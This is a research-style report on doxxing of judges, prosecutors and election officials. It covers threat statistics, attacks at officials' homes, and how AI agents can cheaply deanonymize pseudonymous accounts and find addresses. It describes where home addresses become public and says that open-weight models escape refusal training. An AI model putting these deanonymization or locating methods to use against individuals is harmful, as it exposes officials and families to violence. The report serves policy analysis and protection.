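# How AI-assisted open-source intelligence changes the threat of doxxing public officials

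## What is doxxing, and what does it take to dox a public official?

Doxxing is publishing details that identify or locate a person, without their consent and in a way that exposes them to harassment or attack. The detail is typically a home address, but a private phone number or the real name behind an online alias can do similar damage. The word comes from 1990s hacker circles, where people took revenge by "dropping dox" (documents) that unmasked their target (Douglas, *Doxing*, 2016).

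Judges, prosecutors and election officials are obvious targets for doxxing because their decisions anger people, and someone who cannot overturn a ruling can still try to frighten the person who made it. Finding out where an official lives, or who runs an anonymous account, used to take patience and some skill. AI systems can now do part of the searching and reading. How much this adds to the danger depends a good deal on which official the attacker is targeting and what the attacker already knows.

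### What counts as doxxing

Douglas separates three forms of doxxing by what the victim loses. Deanonymizing doxxing removes anonymity by linking a real name to an alias or an unnamed person. Targeting doxxing removes obscurity by revealing where to find someone. Delegitimizing doxxing attacks credibility with intimate or embarrassing material. The forms often occur together. In Douglas's account, an address gives harassers the means to act, while the damaging material gives them a supposed motive. Posting an official's address beneath an accusation of treason provides both.

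Doxxing can involve information that is already public. The Nuremberg Files, a website that appeared in 1997, listed American doctors who performed abortions, with personal details about them and their families. Some of these details, such as clinic addresses, were probably already public. Douglas still counts the site as targeting doxxing because its makers arranged the information in a way that promoted harassment.

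An insult or a threat is not doxxing if no identifying information comes with it. For *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon*, Zhan, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 doxxing survivors in mainland China and excluded volunteers who reported only insults, rumours or harassment. In their view, doxxing changes who can identify, contact or find the target, and the threats come afterwards. Statistics on threats against judges therefore don't measure how often judges are doxxed.

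Definitions of doxxing differ on whether motive matters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, requires an aim of bullying, intimidating or setting off "a chain of harms". Douglas does not, partly because journalists have unmasked people without malice. For officials, it makes sense to define doxxing by exposure instead of motive, because someone who posts a prosecutor's address and calls it an invitation to peaceful protest has still told hostile strangers where to go.

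Doxxing is also harder to judge when the target is an official, because the public has a real claim to know who exercises power over it. Douglas argues that exposing wrongdoing can justify revealing someone's identity, but only as far as the exposure requires, and that nothing justifies publishing where a person can be physically found. This leaves plenty of room to dispute whether naming police or immigration officers is doxxing at all.

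### Which officials

This report focuses on judges, prosecutors and the people who run elections, from a state's chief election officer to poll workers who serve for a single day. It also covers lawmakers, agency heads and law-enforcement officers, since some of the best-documented cases involve them.

U.S. federal law is narrower. Section 119 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to publish "restricted personal information" about certain people in order to threaten them or to incite or facilitate violence against them. It protects federal officers and employees, as well as jurors, witnesses and informants in federal matters. It protects state and local employees only if someone publishes their details because they took part in or assisted a federal criminal investigation, so most county prosecutors, state judges and poll workers fall outside it. The restricted details are Social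 Security numbers, home addresses, personal phone and fax numbers, and personal email addresses. Names and photos are not included, so unmasking an anonymous official does not by itself break this law.

### Open-source intelligence

Much of the information used in doxxing is lawful to look up. Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, means finding things out from sources that anyone can lawfully consult, such as property records, court files, websites and photos. American intelligence agencies use the term for work on "publicly or commercially available information", according to the CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024). That includes data bought from data brokers, companies that collect personal details from many sources and sell them.

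In practice, the line between open-source intelligence and stolen data is blurry. EFF's guide to preventing doxxing includes databases of hacked customer records in its survey of OSINT resources. Zhan and colleagues interviewed a survivor whose former partner had contacts who could buy a person's entire profile for a few thousand yuan. Stolen data is not open-source in the lawful sense, but an attacker has no particular reason to avoid using it.

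### What the attacker starts with

An attacker who wants to dox a judge, elected prosecutor or member of Congress already has the official's name, which appears on rulings, indictments or ballots, but still has to find out where the official lives.

Sometimes an attacker starts with an anonymous account, or just a piece of text, and tries to work out who is behind it. This is deanonymization. It threatens people whose safety depends on strangers not knowing who they are, such as a poll worker who describes a bad shift on a forum under an alias, or a court clerk who argues about politics under a pseudonym. An attacker can also start with a known person and look for their pseudonymous account. A judge's opponent, for example, might want to find and publish opinions the judge has posted under a pseudonym. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) treats these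 as separate attacks and adds a third, linking several pseudonymous accounts that belong to one person.

Finally, the attacker may have only a photo or video clip, with no name or place attached, and must work out who is in it and where the camera was. Working out the location from what the image shows is called geolocation. With a masked immigration agent or a poll worker filmed at a counting table, the attacker lacks the name. For a judge whose face is already familiar, a snapshot of the back garden could matter more, as a clue to where the judge lives.

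### From public data to harm

It takes up to five stages to get from a public record to a frightened or injured official. Someone chooses a target, identifies the person, locates them and publishes the result, and then someone acts on it. Identification is unnecessary if the name is already known, but otherwise it is the critical stage because, as Douglas points out, a name gives access to public records and databases, which lead to other personal details.

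An attacker can also use an official's home address without publishing it, for example by swatting, which means making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home. The FBI, which also uses the word for hoax calls about schools, hospitals and other public buildings, warns that such calls can end in injuries or deaths. A caller can target a school without research because its address is public, but needs a home address to swat an official at home.

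From no later than December 2020 until January 2024, one ring obtained personal information, including home addresses, and then reported false emergencies, according to the indictment as summarised by the U.S. Secret Service (2024). Its leader, a Romanian citizen named Thomasz Szabo, admitted to targeting more than 75 public officials, four religious institutions and several journalists, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Romanian Citizen Pleads Guilty to ‘Swatting’ Numerous Members of Congress*. The targets included members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and federal judges, and Szabo received a four-year prison sentence in April 2026, as Kunzelman (2026) reports in *Romanian man sentenced to prison for swatting spree*. Strictly speaking, a group that finds an address and uses it without posting it has not doxxed anyone, but the danger to the household is much the same.

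Different people can also carry out different stages, and they need not know each other. In December 2020, after the US presidential election, a website called "Enemies of the People" showed photographs of officials with rifle crosshairs over them, along with what it said were their home addresses. The officials were both Republicans and Democrats, according to The Algemeiner's *US Suspects Iranians Created Website Threatening US Election Officials* (2020). They included the FBI's director and Christopher Krebs, whom President Trump had fired as head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA after Krebs vouched for the election result. The FBI and CISA attributed the site to Iranian actors with near certainty in *Iranian Cyber Actors Responsible for Website Threatening US Election Officials*.

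A follow-up notice, the FBI's *Iranian Cyber Actors Continue to Threaten US Election Officials*, warned that people inside the United States might take up the campaign and harass or attack the officials listed on the site. The notices report direct threats by the Iranian actors, but no physical attack by a reader of the site. The publishers were abroad and could not carry out attacks themselves, so any violence would come from strangers using the names and places they published.

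Swatting involves an even odder relay, since the armed officers at the door believe that they are answering a real emergency.

Publishing someone's personal information takes little skill. Most of the doxxers in the accounts that Zhan and colleagues collected were ordinary users, including strangers from comment sections, classmates and former partners. A smaller group seemed to have technical ability or access to leaked data, and interviewees linked that group to the more sensitive disclosures, such as addresses and identity numbers. Two thirds of the 18 interviewees were students, so this is weak evidence about who targets judges. But it does suggest that finding sensitive information is the harder step. One person who can find an address can supply it to many people who would never have found it themselves, and AI could make finding it easier.

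### The kinds of AI involved

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read, write and reason in ordinary language. Given a few hundred forum posts, it can pick out the remarks that hint at a writer's job or home town. A vision-language model also accepts images, such as photos. An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as web search to carry out a task in many steps. It can run a query, read the results, drop a wrong lead and try another.

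Developers train their models to refuse some harmful requests and can monitor their own services for misuse. Both protections are weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Misuse of these models is harder to prevent and to trace, according to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as summarised by the policy institute IISD.

### Precision and recall

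Tools that put names to accounts or faces make mistakes. Precision and recall are two measures of their accuracy. Suppose someone runs a tool on 100 anonymous accounts, all belonging to people it could in principle identify. The tool names 40 of them, gets 36 right, and gives no answer for the rest. Precision is the share of the tool's identifications that are correct, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the tool identifies correctly, here 36 out of 100, or 36%. Raising precision usually lowers recall, because a tool set to answer only when its confidence is very high makes fewer errors but misses more people.

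Lermen and colleagues selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own professional profiles, removed the identifying details, and had an AI agent search the web for the people behind the accounts. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and misidentified 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. The researchers caution that people who link their own profiles are easier to find than most people who use a pseudonym.

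Precision also depends on how many of the accounts have a findable owner at all. Add to the small example 900 accounts whose owners appear nowhere in the material the tool searches. If it wrongly names just one in a hundred of those, that makes nine more false identifications. Now 36 of 49 names are right, and precision has fallen to 73%, although recall has not moved. Lermen and colleagues give the general formula, which in simplified notation is:

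precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match (0.1 in the example), R is recall (0.36), W is the share of matchable accounts that receive a wrong name (0.04), and F is the share of unmatchable accounts that receive any name (0.01). π is far smaller when someone searches all the accounts on a local forum for one poll worker's alias, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce wrong matches that far outnumber the correct one.

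Errors of this kind harm bystanders. Douglas mentions the man *Newsweek* named as the inventor of Bitcoin, who has denied it ever since. A patient attacker will want high precision, but someone posting a name to an angry crowd may not care whether it is the right one, and the wrong person can then get the phone calls.

### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection people get because public facts about them take effort to find. The phrase gained legal standing in the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal-history file, or "rap sheet", of a businessman named Charles Medico. They argued that he had little privacy interest in the file, since arrests and convictions are public events. The Court disagreed, contrasting records that someone might find after a diligent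 search of courthouses, archives and police stations across the country with "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". Compiling the scattered facts changed the privacy interest, even though each fact had been public.

The ruling settled what the government must release under the Freedom of Information Act and did not address what private people may compile for themselves. It also concerned a private citizen. In the lower court, Judge Starr had agreed that compiled records deserve more protection but thought the public interest might prevail if the file belonged to someone in high office.

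The main argument about AI and doxxing is that language models remove practical obscurity. Lermen and colleagues make this argument explicitly for pseudonymous accounts. They do not claim that the models investigate better than a skilled person, since the clues are ones a person would notice. But each run of their agent took minutes and cost between one and four dollars, for work that could take a human investigator hours. At that price, an attacker no longer needs a special reason to go after a particular person.

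If that is right, the effect should vary between officials. When a judge's home address is already for sale, AI might save an attacker only an afternoon. A poll worker or a masked agent may have little protection except obscurity, which has helped until now because few people would have spent the hours it took to find them.

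## How often are judges, prosecutors and election officials threatened?

Of these officials, only federal judges have a regular public count of the threats against them. Evidence for the others comes from surveys, criminal cases and occasional figures that agencies have given to Congress or the press.

### Federal judges

The U.S. Marshals Service protects federal judges, prosecutors and courthouses, and investigates communications, contacts and behaviour that could endanger them. Its *Protective Investigations* (2026) gives three figures for each fiscal year (October to September). "Total investigations" counts every file the service worked on, whoever the target was. "Total threats to judges" counts a judge each time an investigation names them as a target. "Unique judges" counts each targeted judge only once a year. For example, if a man writes a letter threatening three judges and a different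 man later phones in a threat against one of them, the totals are two investigations, four threats and three judges.

| Fiscal year | Threats to judges | Different judges targeted | Investigations (all targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 403 | 302 | 1,362 |
| 2023 | 630 | 455 | 1,060 |
| 2024 | 509 | 379 | 822 |
| 2025 | 564 | 396 | 807 |
| 2026 (to June 15) | 347 | 266 | 477 |

Threats to judges rose 11% in fiscal 2025 but stayed below the 2023 peak. The 396 judges targeted in fiscal 2025 were about one in seven of those the Marshals protect. Fiscal 2026 would end with roughly 490 threats, fewer than the year before, if the pace of its first eight and a half months continued, but that projection is shaky because threats don't arrive evenly. Monyak (2025), in *Federal Judges Got Over 500 Threats Since October, Marshals Say*, reported 513 threats up to September 2, 2025, so the last four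 weeks of that fiscal year added about 50 more.

The U.S. Marshals Service's total investigations fell by 41% between 2022 and 2025, while threats to judges rose by 40%. The total can fall even as threats to judges rise because the service also protects about 30,300 federal prosecutors and court officials, according to its *2026 Facts and Figures* (2026). At least 959 investigations named no judge in 2022, compared with at least 243 in 2025. The Marshals don't explain the fall. Threats against court staff may have declined, or the service may have become more selective about opening investigations.

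In February 2024, news outlets reported a total of 457 for fiscal 2023, up from 224 in fiscal 2021, but disagreed about what the Marshals had counted. Barr (2024) wrote of 457 judges in *Federal judges, prosecutors see triple-digit increase in threats in 2023*. CBS News (2024) reported 457 incidents in *Threats to federal judges have risen every year since 2019*, and Whitehurst wrote in *Threats to federal judges have more than doubled in 'alarming' spike* that the Marshals had investigated 457 threats.

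The older series almost certainly counted judges rather than threats. Its figures of 300 for 2022 and 457 for 2023 nearly match the 302 and 455 different judges in the current table, whereas the table's threat totals for those years are 403 and 630. The small gaps are probably later corrections. Bloomberg Law's *US Marshals Blind Spots Leave Judges Vulnerable to Threats* gives a series of "substantiated threats", running from 178 in 2019 to 311 in 2022, which is close enough to the count of judges that it may be much the same thing.

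The number of judges threatened rose 77%, from 224 in 2021 to 396 in 2025. Comparing the 224 judges with the 564 threats made in 2025 would wrongly suggest that the number had grown to two and a half times its 2021 level, because one judge can receive several threats.

Some published figures are much larger. *Perceptions and Experiences with Judicial Security Threats* (McDermott, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) cites 926 incidents involving federal judges in 2015 and 4,511 in 2021. Those totals include "inappropriate communications", a category that covers unsettling messages with no threat in them. Chief Justice Roberts used a similarly broad measure when he wrote in his 2024 year-end report, quoted in the Judicature article *Staying Safe*, that hostile threats and communications had more than tripled in a decade.

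Two other measures suggest that the most serious cases are growing faster than the total. The agency that administers the federal courts reported that "security incidents of significant concern" rose 57% in fiscal 2025 and were on pace to rise again in 2026, according to ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026). The number of judges who needed enhanced security because of high-profile cases rose from 67 in April 2025 to 93 in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Report Increased Security Needs Due to Rising Threats* (2026). Inkstick's *Deep Dive* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court's police force expected threats against the justices to rise 38% in 2026, after a 25% rise the year before. The percentages from the courts agency and the Supreme Court police are hard to interpret without the number of incidents.

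ABA Journal's *Judges seek greater security amid escalating threats* (2025) reports that threats against judges rose more than 300% between May 2024 and March 2025. This is the weakest figure in circulation. Inkstick, apparently describing the same research, says the count covered social media posts that were violent or called for impeachment. Calling for a judge's impeachment is ordinary political speech, so the figure is a poor measure of danger.

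The U.S. Marshals Service has so far been slow to explain its terms. In April 2025 the advocacy group Fix the Court asked it under the Freedom of Information Act what counts as a threat or an investigation, and how many arrests had followed. Ten months later, in its *Interim Response to Freedom of Information/Privacy Act Request 2025-USMS-001209* (2026), the Service referred the group to the public table and promised further releases.

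### Prosecutors

The best figures for prosecutors are old and cover only federal ones. The Marshals counted 68 federal prosecutors who were targets of threats in fiscal 2021 and 155 in fiscal 2023, according to a CNN report carried by KION. Like the 457 judges, these were people whose cases seemed serious enough to investigate. The Marshals' current table has no column for prosecutors, so it is unclear whether the rise continued. The 155 can't be reliably converted into a rate, because the 30,300 people the Marshals protect besides judges include court officials as well as prosecutors.

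State and county prosecutors handle most American criminal cases, but there seems to be no national count of threats against them. They include elected district attorneys, who are more exposed than most federal prosecutors.

### State judges

No national repository exists for threats against state judges either. About half of state judges have no duty to report threats to any central body, according to McDermott and colleagues, and a judge asked about "court security threats" may think only of what happens in the courtroom. A bill to create a threat intelligence centre for state and local judges passed the Senate unanimously but stalled in the House, according to SAN's *From pizza intimidation to murder attempts, American judges are under attack*.

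The best substitute is a survey that McDermott and colleagues ran through the National Judicial College, which trains judges from every state. They drew a random sample of 2,000 judges, half of them women, who had taken one of its courses or webinars between 2017 and 2021, and 398 replied. Of these, 70.3% had received an inappropriate communication since becoming a judge and 56.1% had received a threat, defined as a message expressing an intent or desire to cause harm. Eight judges (2%) reported a physical attack.

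These are career totals from judges who had spent an average of ten and a half years on the bench, so the 56.1% can't be compared with the one in seven federal judges who received threats in a single year. Judges with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply, as the researchers acknowledge, and people forget minor incidents. The sample also included 43 administrative law judges, 17 tribal judges and three federal judges.

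In the survey, 90.2% of the judges agreed that they worried about personal details such as their home address being available online, the highest agreement with any statement about safety. Among judges who had never had a worrying security experience, the share was still 81.3%.

### Election officials

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, surveys the local officials who run American elections. For its *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), it emailed 8,760 officials between January 27 and February 26 and received 834 responses. It weighted the responses by region and jurisdiction size to make them resemble the whole group.

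In the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), 32% of the officials said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job. The survey defined abuse as demeaning or offensive comments or actions, so an insulting email could qualify. Fourteen percent said they had been threatened. Of those, 65% (about 9% of all respondents) had been threatened in person, most often at the office.

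Just under 10% of the officials invited took part. The survey's stated margin of error, three percentage points either way, allows for chance but not for the possibility that people with a story to tell are more likely to answer. A simple formula shows how much that could matter. If p is the share of respondents who report harassment, and harassed officials are k times as likely to reply as others, the true share is:

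p / (p + k(1 − p))

With p at 32% and k at 2, the true share of harassed officials is 19%. But harassed officials might be less willing to reply, perhaps because they are wary of links in emails from strangers. With k at one half, the true share is 48%. Under the same two assumptions, the share who had received a threat is about 8% or 25%, instead of 14%. These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows the real value of k, but even 8% would mean more than 600 threatened officials on the Brennan Center's mailing list.

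The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025) received 858 responses to 8,491 invitations and found that 38% of respondents had experienced threats, harassment or abuse, six points lower than a year earlier. A similar bias probably affects each year's survey, so the change between years is somewhat more reliable than any single year's level. The drop is larger than chance would usually produce. It might reflect a quieter period, since the 2025 survey came about six months after a presidential election.

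The percentage could also have fallen because of turnover. The published question gives no time limit, so officials may have counted every threat since they took the job. The survey covers only serving officials, so it leaves out anyone who quit because of threats. If people threatened in 2020 resigned and newcomers replaced them, the percentage would fall even if the work were no safer.

Police records would miss a good deal too. In 2025, officials had not reported nearly two in five threats to law enforcement.

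Portland State University's Elections & Voting Information Center (EVIC) has run a separate national survey of local election officials seven times since 2018. EVIC asks more than the Brennan Center does about the consequences of threats, including whether they led staff to leave or offices to change their security. But it rotates its threat questions in and out of the survey over several years, so the results don't form an unbroken yearly series. EVIC's overview of the survey lists topics but no results. Properly checking the Brennan Center's 32% figure would require the underlying data, which EVIC invites researchers to request.

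### Criminal cases

Federal prosecutors charged 126 people in 2025 with threatening federal or top state officials, more than three times as many as a decade earlier. CBS News' *Inside the surge of threats against public officials* (2026) counted these cases using court records from all 94 federal districts. Its reporters looked for charges under the laws against threatening the president and his successors and against sending threatening communications.

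Of the 126 cases, 12 involved threats against judges, 41 against President Trump or former presidents Biden or Obama, 29 against federal law enforcement, 21 against members of Congress, and 50 against other officials. Some cases are counted more than once because one defendant can threaten several kinds of official. A Minnesota man has pleaded not guilty to charges over 15 online comments about a Supreme Court justice, seven federal judges and 11 lawmakers.

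Twelve cases is a small number next to the 564 threats against judges recorded in fiscal 2025. Part of the gap exists because one defendant can make many threats and many hostile messages are lawful speech. Even so, NYU's Rule of Law Lab (2026), which worked with the Berkeley Judicial Institute to study threats to judges, concluded that prosecutors rarely bring charges over threats, doxxing or swatting aimed at federal judges. The FBI's director testified in September 2025 that the bureau had 17 open investigations into threats against federal judges, according to ABA Journal's *As judges face more threats, only the Supreme Court gets new security* (2025).

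Prosecution figures also depend on the government's priorities. Seamus Hughes, an extremism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told CBS News that cases over threats to education and health officials were more common at the height of the pandemic, and that prosecutors also brought cases over threats to election officials in 2020. He linked the recent growth in cases over threats to law-enforcement agents partly to the current administration's wish to protect them. A rise in cases can therefore mean more threats, more effort by prosecutors, or both.

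In 2025 the U.S. Capitol Police investigated 14,938 concerning statements, behaviours and communications directed at members of Congress, their families and staff, and the Capitol itself, up from 9,474 in 2024 and just over 8,000 in 2023. This count is closer to the Marshals' broad tally of inappropriate communications than to their table of threats.

Figures like these are scarce for other countries. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the U.S. courts, describes individual attacks on judges or courthouses in Iran, Brazil and South Korea but gives no rates. These incidents show that violence against judges is not only an American problem.

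### Effects on officials' work

Two interview studies published on August 31, 2026 give the fullest picture of how threats affect federal judges. *Protecting Judges from Rising Threats* (Brennan Center, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 sitting and retired judges from 10 of the 12 regional circuits. Republican presidents had nominated eight of the judges. Researchers at NYU and Berkeley interviewed 34 sitting judges between October 2025 and July 2026, according to the legal news site Above the Law (2026). Apart from two magistrate judges, their sample was split evenly between Democratic and Republican nominees, so party is less likely to explain what they heard.

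Neither study can show how common an experience is, because judges with something to report were presumably more willing to talk. The samples also overlap by at least one judge, Esther Salas.

Some of the judges said they had paid for their own security or restricted their children's routines, and some worried that accepting government protection could leave them with a tax bill. One judge built a safe room after someone posted the floor plan of the judge's home online. The judge's chambers received more than 700 threatening calls after a ruling on immigration enforcement.

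Nearly every sitting judge in the Brennan Center study said that threats had not changed their rulings. One judge in the NYU and Berkeley study said that, out of fear for their family's safety, they had spent nearly an hour considering a different ruling before settling on the one the law required. Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, told the ABA Journal that he had been hesitant to make rulings, especially against President Trump or his administration, after watching colleagues receive death threats and bomb threats.

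Self-reports are weak evidence of whether threats change judges' rulings, because judges have reason to say that fear doesn't sway them and may not notice if it does. A better test would compare judges' rulings before and after a threat, or compare threatened judges with colleagues hearing similar cases. None of this research does that, but the interviews do establish that fear has entered some judges' deliberations.

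Most of the evidence on recruitment and retention is about intentions and worries. Some judges the Brennan Center interviewed had considered leaving the bench, and others thought the personal toll would deter good candidates. John Coughenour, a Reagan appointee who has served for 45 years, told CBS News that if he were in his thirties or forties with young children, the risk of violence would be a factor in deciding whether to join the federal bench. One judge in the National Judicial College survey did report retiring, and gave a defendant's death threats and the light sentence that followed as a major reason.

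More than half of the election officials in the 2026 survey feared that threats and harassment would make it harder to recruit or keep election workers. Their answers are a forecast, while EVIC asks about actual departures.

Nearly a third of the state judges McDermott and colleagues surveyed had carried a gun for protection at some point since becoming a judge, and 77.6% said they limited their personal information online. Judges who had received an inappropriate communication tended to take more precautions, but the survey was conducted only once, so it can't show which came first.

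### Nobody counts doxxing

None of these sources separately counts officials who have been doxxed, and none records how an attacker found an address. The Marshals' table has no column for doxxing, and the Brennan Center survey's definitions of harassment, abuse and threats do not include publishing a home address. McDermott and colleagues measured how many judges worry about their address being online, not how many have had it posted by someone hostile. The CBS News analysis covered charges for making threats, so a person charged only with publishing an official's restricted personal information would not be among the 126. The Capitol Police total combines every kind of concerning behaviour.

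NYU's Rule of Law Lab recommended that the Marshals and the courts collect and publish reliable data on threats, investigations and prosecutions. The data would be more useful for studying doxxing if they also recorded whether the official's address had appeared online beforehand and where the attacker got it. Investigators might learn the source of the address from a suspect's devices, but only a minority of cases end with a suspect.

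This gap matters for judging what AI adds, because many threats don't require a home address. The state judges received most of their threats at the courthouse, and election officials threatened in person were usually threatened at the office. Anyone can find those places and the phone number of a judge's chambers. Better tools for locating people would mainly affect threats that reach officials at home. Those threats are a small share of the total, so they could change a lot without moving it much. The Marshals' count of threats peaked in fiscal 2023 and has been lower since, even as AI models became far better at searching and reading. This doesn't show that AI has left officials' homes as safe as before, because the count doesn't distinguish a threat phoned to a judge's chambers from one left on the judge's doorstep.

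## How have attackers found officials' homes without AI?

To threaten officials at home, attackers need their addresses, and a short search could find most home addresses in the United States long before language models could do the searching. Government offices record addresses, data brokers copy them and combine them with other details, and search engines show the results to anyone who types in a name.

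### How a home address becomes public

Property records are the most dependable source of home addresses. When someone buys a house, the county files a deed naming the buyer and the property, so that lenders and later buyers can tell who owns it. Many counties have put these files online. James Bredar, a federal judge in Maryland, told state lawmakers that the state made deeds and land records for judges' homes public and that people could get an address with "just a few clicks", according to FIPA, a Canadian privacy association.

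Other records cover renters. Election offices keep every voter's address and share their voter lists with parties and campaigns, and in some states with anyone. Lawsuits and divorces can leave an address in a court file. Federal campaign committees must report the name and mailing address of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle. The code of conduct for federal judges tells them not to donate to candidates, so campaign-finance records expose prosecutors and lawmakers more than judges.

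Elected officials often give out their addresses themselves. In Minnesota an official's home address is normally private, but it becomes public once the official discloses it. Many legislators do so to prove they live in the district they represent, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *How did shooter find Minnesota lawmakers’ homes?* (2025). The legislature's website listed lawmakers' addresses for years. Ron Latz, a Democratic state senator, told the newspaper that knowing their legislators live nearby gives voters a sense of accountability.

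Data brokers build profiles by collecting copies of these scattered public records, adding commercial data, and matching the entries that seem to belong to one person. The commercial data comes from everyday activities such as ordering goods online, joining a rewards programme or ordering a pizza, which all produce information that companies can sell, according to The Star's *What are 'people search' websites* (2025).

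Some brokers sell to the public through people-search websites, where anyone can enter a name and get addresses, phone numbers and relatives, either free or for a small fee. One person's record can reveal where the whole household lives, so laws that protect judges' addresses tend to cover spouses and children too.

Deleting an address from its original source does little once data brokers have copied it. The Minnesota Star Tribune reports that people-search sites hold information that was public at some point and keep it until they choose to remove it. Jim Abeler, a Republican state senator who has lived in the same house for 40 years, told the paper that trying to scrub his details from the internet would make no difference.

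Federal court figures give some idea of how many copies exist. After Congress passed a judicial privacy law in 2022, the courts hired a vendor that worked with data brokers to remove 3 million pieces of judges' personal information, Bloomberg Law reported in 2023. About 1,700 judges and family members had enrolled in the courts' programme by that December. If both figures cover the same people, each had an average of roughly 1,750 entries online.

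In 2021 the judiciary warned that judges' personal information was often available "at little or no cost" (U.S. Courts, *Judiciary Affirms Need for Bill to Protect Federal Judges*).

The listings' error rate is harder to determine. Brokers can confuse two people with the same name, or show a house that someone sold years ago. These errors would slow down an attacker who plans to visit, but he can check an address by watching the house. Someone who only wants to send police or a pizza delivery may never check, so they would arrive at the wrong person's home.

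### Attacks on officials at home

Four attacks or plots since 2020 have shaped the American debate about officials' addresses. In each case, people have blamed the internet for leading the attacker to the house, but the evidence varies considerably.

On July 19, 2020, Roy Den Hollander, a lawyer who had appeared before federal judge Esther Salas, went to her New Jersey home posing as a delivery driver, killed her son and badly wounded her husband. He had "researched Judge Esther Salas's home address on the internet", according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2025). The judiciary's account, in Omaha Daily Record's *Federal Judiciary Calls on Congress to Pass Security Bill*, agrees. Neither account names the website or record he used, and the court had no need to verify how he found the address, because it was giving background to a dispute over New Jersey's privacy law.

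Den Hollander also knew far more than an address. The FBI said he kept a detailed dossier on Salas, according to Good Morning America. Salas told a conference that it included her routes to work and the church her family attended, Bloomberg Law reported. *Assessing Daniel's Law* (Goldberg, 2023) reports that she blames "open-source information" for letting him track her. That is probably only part of the explanation, since no public record lists a person's route to work. In Rosenberg's *In Daniel's Name* (2023), an interview by a fellow judge, Salas recalled that the gunman had watched the house the day before the shooting, and that she had met his eyes while walking her dogs.

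Investigators found that he had a list of more than a dozen targets, including three other judges. Police also found a similar file on Justice Sonia Sotomayor, according to Salas.

**Brett Kavanaugh, 2022.** Just after 1 a.m. on June 8, Nicholas Roske, who now goes by Sophie, arrived by taxi outside Justice Kavanaugh's house with a pistol. Roske saw two deputy marshals on guard, walked past, and later called 911. This is the best-documented of the four cases because investigators recovered Roske's search history.

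In the Justice Department's *Government's Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2025), prosecutors counted about 27 searches concerning the justice whose house Roske went to, and about 16, 10 and 9 concerning three other justices. The searches for each justice included the home address. By June 4, Roske had saved a map marking where, according to prosecutors, Roske believed the four lived. The total of about 62 searches includes some on the justices' names alone, so finding the addresses probably took fewer.

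The search counts don't show which result led Roske to the house. The Daily Wire, a conservative news outlet, reported that Roske found it from press photographs of protests outside. Activists had published justices' addresses after the draft ruling overturning *Roe v. Wade* leaked in May 2022, and protesters had gone to the homes. If that account is right, activists who wanted a demonstration and photographers who were covering it helped lead a would-be killer to the house.

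The judge sentenced Roske to 97 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for at least 30 years.

On October 19, 2023, Andrew Wilkinson, a county circuit judge in Maryland, ruled against Pedro Argote in a divorce and custody case. Police say Argote shot him dead outside his home later that day. How Argote found the house is uncertain.

Wilkinson's widow told lawmakers that a man had begun searching online for the family's address in July, according to Maryland Matters' *Slain judge’s wife urges Md. lawmakers to ‘make things right’*. WMAR's *Bill to protect Judge's personal information* quotes her testimony that by the day of the murder, "the internet led him to Drew". But police say Argote followed the judge home after the ruling, according to WUSA9's *Widow of judge shot to death urges for change to protect judges*, and NBC Washington reported that it was unclear how he got the address.

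Both accounts could be true. Argote might have known the address and followed Wilkinson to be sure of catching him there, or he might have searched for three months, failed, and then followed him. In the second case, no privacy law would have hidden the house from him. The published evidence doesn't show which happened.

Early on June 14, 2025, Vance Boelter, posing as a police officer, killed state representative Melissa Hortman, the top Democrat in the Minnesota House, and her husband. He also shot and wounded state senator John Hoffman and his wife at their home. FOX6's *Minnesota lawmaker shootings* cites prosecutors as saying he went to at least four lawmakers' homes that morning.

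Police found notebooks in Boelter's car with the names of more than 45 state and federal officials. Hortman's home address was next to her name. One notebook also listed 11 people-search websites, and experts quoted by The Record called the list the strongest evidence yet tying data brokers to the murder of a public official. According to Gizmodo, Boelter had also written that "most property records in America are public". Gizmodo reported as fact that he got his victims' addresses from brokers.

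The evidence does not show that he got an address from a people-search site. The passage of the FBI's affidavit quoted by The Record describes him only as "identifying several websites" of this kind. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that it was unclear whether he used those sites or public directories. The legislature's website still listed lawmakers' addresses on the morning of the attack, and staff removed them afterwards. If Hortman's was among them, he could have found it there for free.

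Hoffman's name was not in the notebooks, but his district was. Boelter must have worked out who represented the district and where he lived, or recorded those details elsewhere. Web-connected AI tools were common by June 2025, but the research aids police described were handwritten lists.

AP's *Man pleads guilty to killing a top Minnesota Democrat and her husband* (2026) reports that Boelter pleaded guilty in federal court in June 2026, after prosecutors said they would not seek the death penalty. Roske also pleaded guilty, and Den Hollander and Argote died before anyone could arrest them. Prosecutors have to prove who fired the gun, but they seldom have to prove which website the gunman read. These outcomes therefore help explain why there is so little evidence about which websites attackers used, a point legislators care about.

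Accounts of older attacks are no clearer about how the attackers found the homes. In 2013 a man hid in a hedge by the house of Timothy Corrigan, a federal judge in Florida who had sentenced him five years earlier, and fired a rifle through the window. The bullet missed Corrigan's head by 1.6 inches. Bloomberg Law's detailed account doesn't explain how the man found the house. In June 2022 a man killed John Roemer, a retired Wisconsin judge who had sentenced him years earlier, in Roemer's home. Salas mentioned that case to Rosenberg in support of the privacy law, but she did not say that the killer had found the address online.

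### Swatting and pizza deliveries

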